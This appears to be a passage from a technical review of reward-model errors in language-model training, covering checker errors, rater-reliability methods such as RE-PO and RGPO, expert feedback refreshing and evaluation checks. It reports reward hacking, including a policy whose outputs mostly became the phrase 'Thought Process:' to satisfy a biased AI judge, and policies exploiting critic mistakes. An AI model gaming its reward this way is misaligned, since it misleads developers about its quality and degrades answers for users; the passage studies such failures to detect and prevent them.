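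*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, reports final accuracies in that experiment of 64.3% with the trigger "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's outputs, because it gave the model too little advantage. In a similar case from the review, an AI judge tended to accept answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". By contrast, faulty software tests that the policy did not learn to exploit inflated its training score without changing its accuracy on new problems.

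Random errors can harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite one model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped and another that lost less than four points when 40% were flipped. Of the 46 training studies they reviewed, 44 used Qwen models, and the review mostly excludes reward models trained on human preferences, so it is indirect evidence about assisted raters. It does support the warning by McAleese and colleagues that a critic's consistent biases could make RLHF less effective.

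### Learning reliability during training

Some methods estimate which labels to trust while they train the model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine the idea behind the Dawid-Skene model with direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Let p be the model's current probability for the preference that a rater recorded, and η the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

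w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η)).

If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 30%, a label from a rater with η = 0.9 is still 79% likely to be correct, but one from a rater with η = 0.6 is only 39% likely. RE-PO then repeats three steps on small batches of data:

1. Calculate w for each label.
2. Train the model with w as a soft label, so that a label with w below one half pulls towards the opposite preference.
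3. Move each rater's η a little towards the average w of that rater's labels in the batch.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length. Compared with ordinary direct preference optimisation, RE-PO raised this win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. In a separate test with one or two simulated raters and random noise, RE-PO's estimates of the raters' reliabilities closely followed the true values.

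RE-PO is sensitive to its settings. On another dataset, the win rate was 28.5% without RE-PO, 35.5% when every rater started at η = 0.9, and about 31% with each of three other starting values. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that if the starting model has badly wrong preferences, RE-PO may trust the wrong labels.

A newer method, RGPO, estimates reliability before training the model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published it in July 2026. It first fits a Dawid-Skene model with three possible labels (a is better, b is better, or a tie) and drops the pairs it considers ties. It then weights each remaining pair by how strongly the reliable raters agree:

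consistency = 1 − entropy of the reliability-weighted vote

weight = ½ × (tanh(consistency / λ) + 1)

The entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable raters, a 5 to 0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 4 to 1 vote 0.64 and a 3 to 2 vote 0.51, so the 3 to 2 vote keeps more than half the influence of the unanimous one.

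On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the consistency weights, so most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. Those estimates also raised the share of pairs treated as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the benefit may come from leaving out unclear pairs. Both sets of experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, and neither involved raters who had seen an AI critique.

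Neither method can detect an error that most raters share, because nothing in the labels distinguishes it from a correct judgment that most raters share. Suppose that, on the pairs the example panel's critic misjudges, RE-PO has already learned to give the worse program a probability of 80%, and all raters have an estimated reliability of 0.75. A rater who copied the critic gets w = 92%. A rater who correctly rejected the critique gets w = 43%, so the correct label now trains the model slightly towards the wrong answer. The dissenter's estimated reliability also falls. RGPO has a similar problem, because it gives unanimous votes the most weight, and 96% of the panel's unanimous votes on these pairs are wrong. Repeating the question would not help if raters saw the same critique again.

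### Refreshing scarce expert feedback

Correcting a shared error takes information from outside the panel, and experts can supply only a little of it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to make that feedback go further. They used a small AI model as the reward model, and their fullest version of the method works as follows:

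1. Train the reward model on an expert's written assessments of the policy's outputs.
2. Train the policy on the resulting rewards for a few hundred steps.
3. Have the expert assess fresh outputs from the new policy, and train the reward model on those assessments.
4. Continue training the policy with the updated reward model.

One experiment trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and another trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit for improvement. A fixed, untrained reward model achieved only 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for plans before further training made the outputs worse. Refreshing the reward model achieved about 80% of the improvement for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For plans, refreshing achieved the full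 improvement with ten times fewer assessments.

A reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores began giving the policy misleading rewards within 200 steps of every update, even with as many assessments as the most successful version. Using the written comments without the scores worked as well as using both. This supports keeping the text of raters' bug reports, because a preference label alone omits their reasons.

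Both experiments used a stronger Claude model as the "expert", and human experts might be less consistent or more expensive to learn from. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. For assisted rating, who gives the fresh feedback matters as much as when they give it. Raters who use the same critic would repeat its mistakes on the new outputs, so the experts should work without it.

### Checks before and after training

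Before training the policy, the developer can train two reward models on the same pairs, one with assisted labels and one with unassisted labels. The two groups of raters should be comparable. Pairs that the two models rank differently are good candidates for expert review, since the critic may have changed the result. The comparison can't show which model is right unless the correct answers are known.

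The known answers used to test the reward model must not come from assisted raters. On the example panel, these raters agree with the critic more often than with the truth, so testing against their labels would favour a reward model that always follows the critic.

A better test set combines expert-labeled pairs that the critic is known to misjudge with a random sample of ordinary pairs. The developer should report accuracy on the two parts separately. In the example with reassuring comments, a reward model trained on assisted labels would score 80% on ordinary work and 0% on the pairs the critic misjudges. The data collected by Shi and colleagues are a useful starting point because they include known answers and both assisted and unassisted ratings of the same items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 1,370 of these items wrong when answering on its own, but those answers could differ from the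 advice that raters saw.

A reward model that scores well on a test doesn't always train a good policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with different AI judges, using a separate rating of each policy's quality. With one specially trained judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained for the same length of time with a judge that lacked this special training was rated 542. In another experiment, the judge that was most accurate on fixed data did not produce the best policy.

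The developer therefore needs to keep checking the reward for errors as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. If the reward rises while experts' ratings fall, the policy is exploiting an error. Ye and Benton checked for this every 50 steps with 100 expert assessments in some of their experiments. They found the damage difficult to reverse, so a developer should save earlier versions of the policy and return to the best one.

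The critic and the raters need a new audit too. Suppose training has raised the share of pairs that the panel's critic misjudges from 20% to 50%. Assisted raters are now right on 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60% of pairs, while raters working alone are still right on 70%. The critic that helped at the start now makes the labels worse, and an audit of the old outputs would not show this.

### The missing comparison

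No published experiment appears to compare final policies trained on assisted labels with those trained on unassisted labels, and the CriticGPT experiments stopped before this step. It is therefore still unknown whether assistance improves the model that developers release.

The closest available comparison, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), replaces human labels altogether. It compares two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one trained with a reward model built on human labels and the other with a reward model built on labels that an AI generated without human supervision. The two assistants performed equally well on average. The one trained on AI labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Another AI reward model scored the assistants, so it may have shared preferences with the AI that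 wrote the labels.

For a direct test, researchers would randomly assign raters to judge the same pairs with or without a critic, train a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, and repeat the training several times. Experts who had not seen the critic's output would then compare the policies. The researchers would need to report results separately for the kinds of output the critic tends to misjudge, because improvement on other outputs could hide that a policy had learned to exploit the critic's mistakes.
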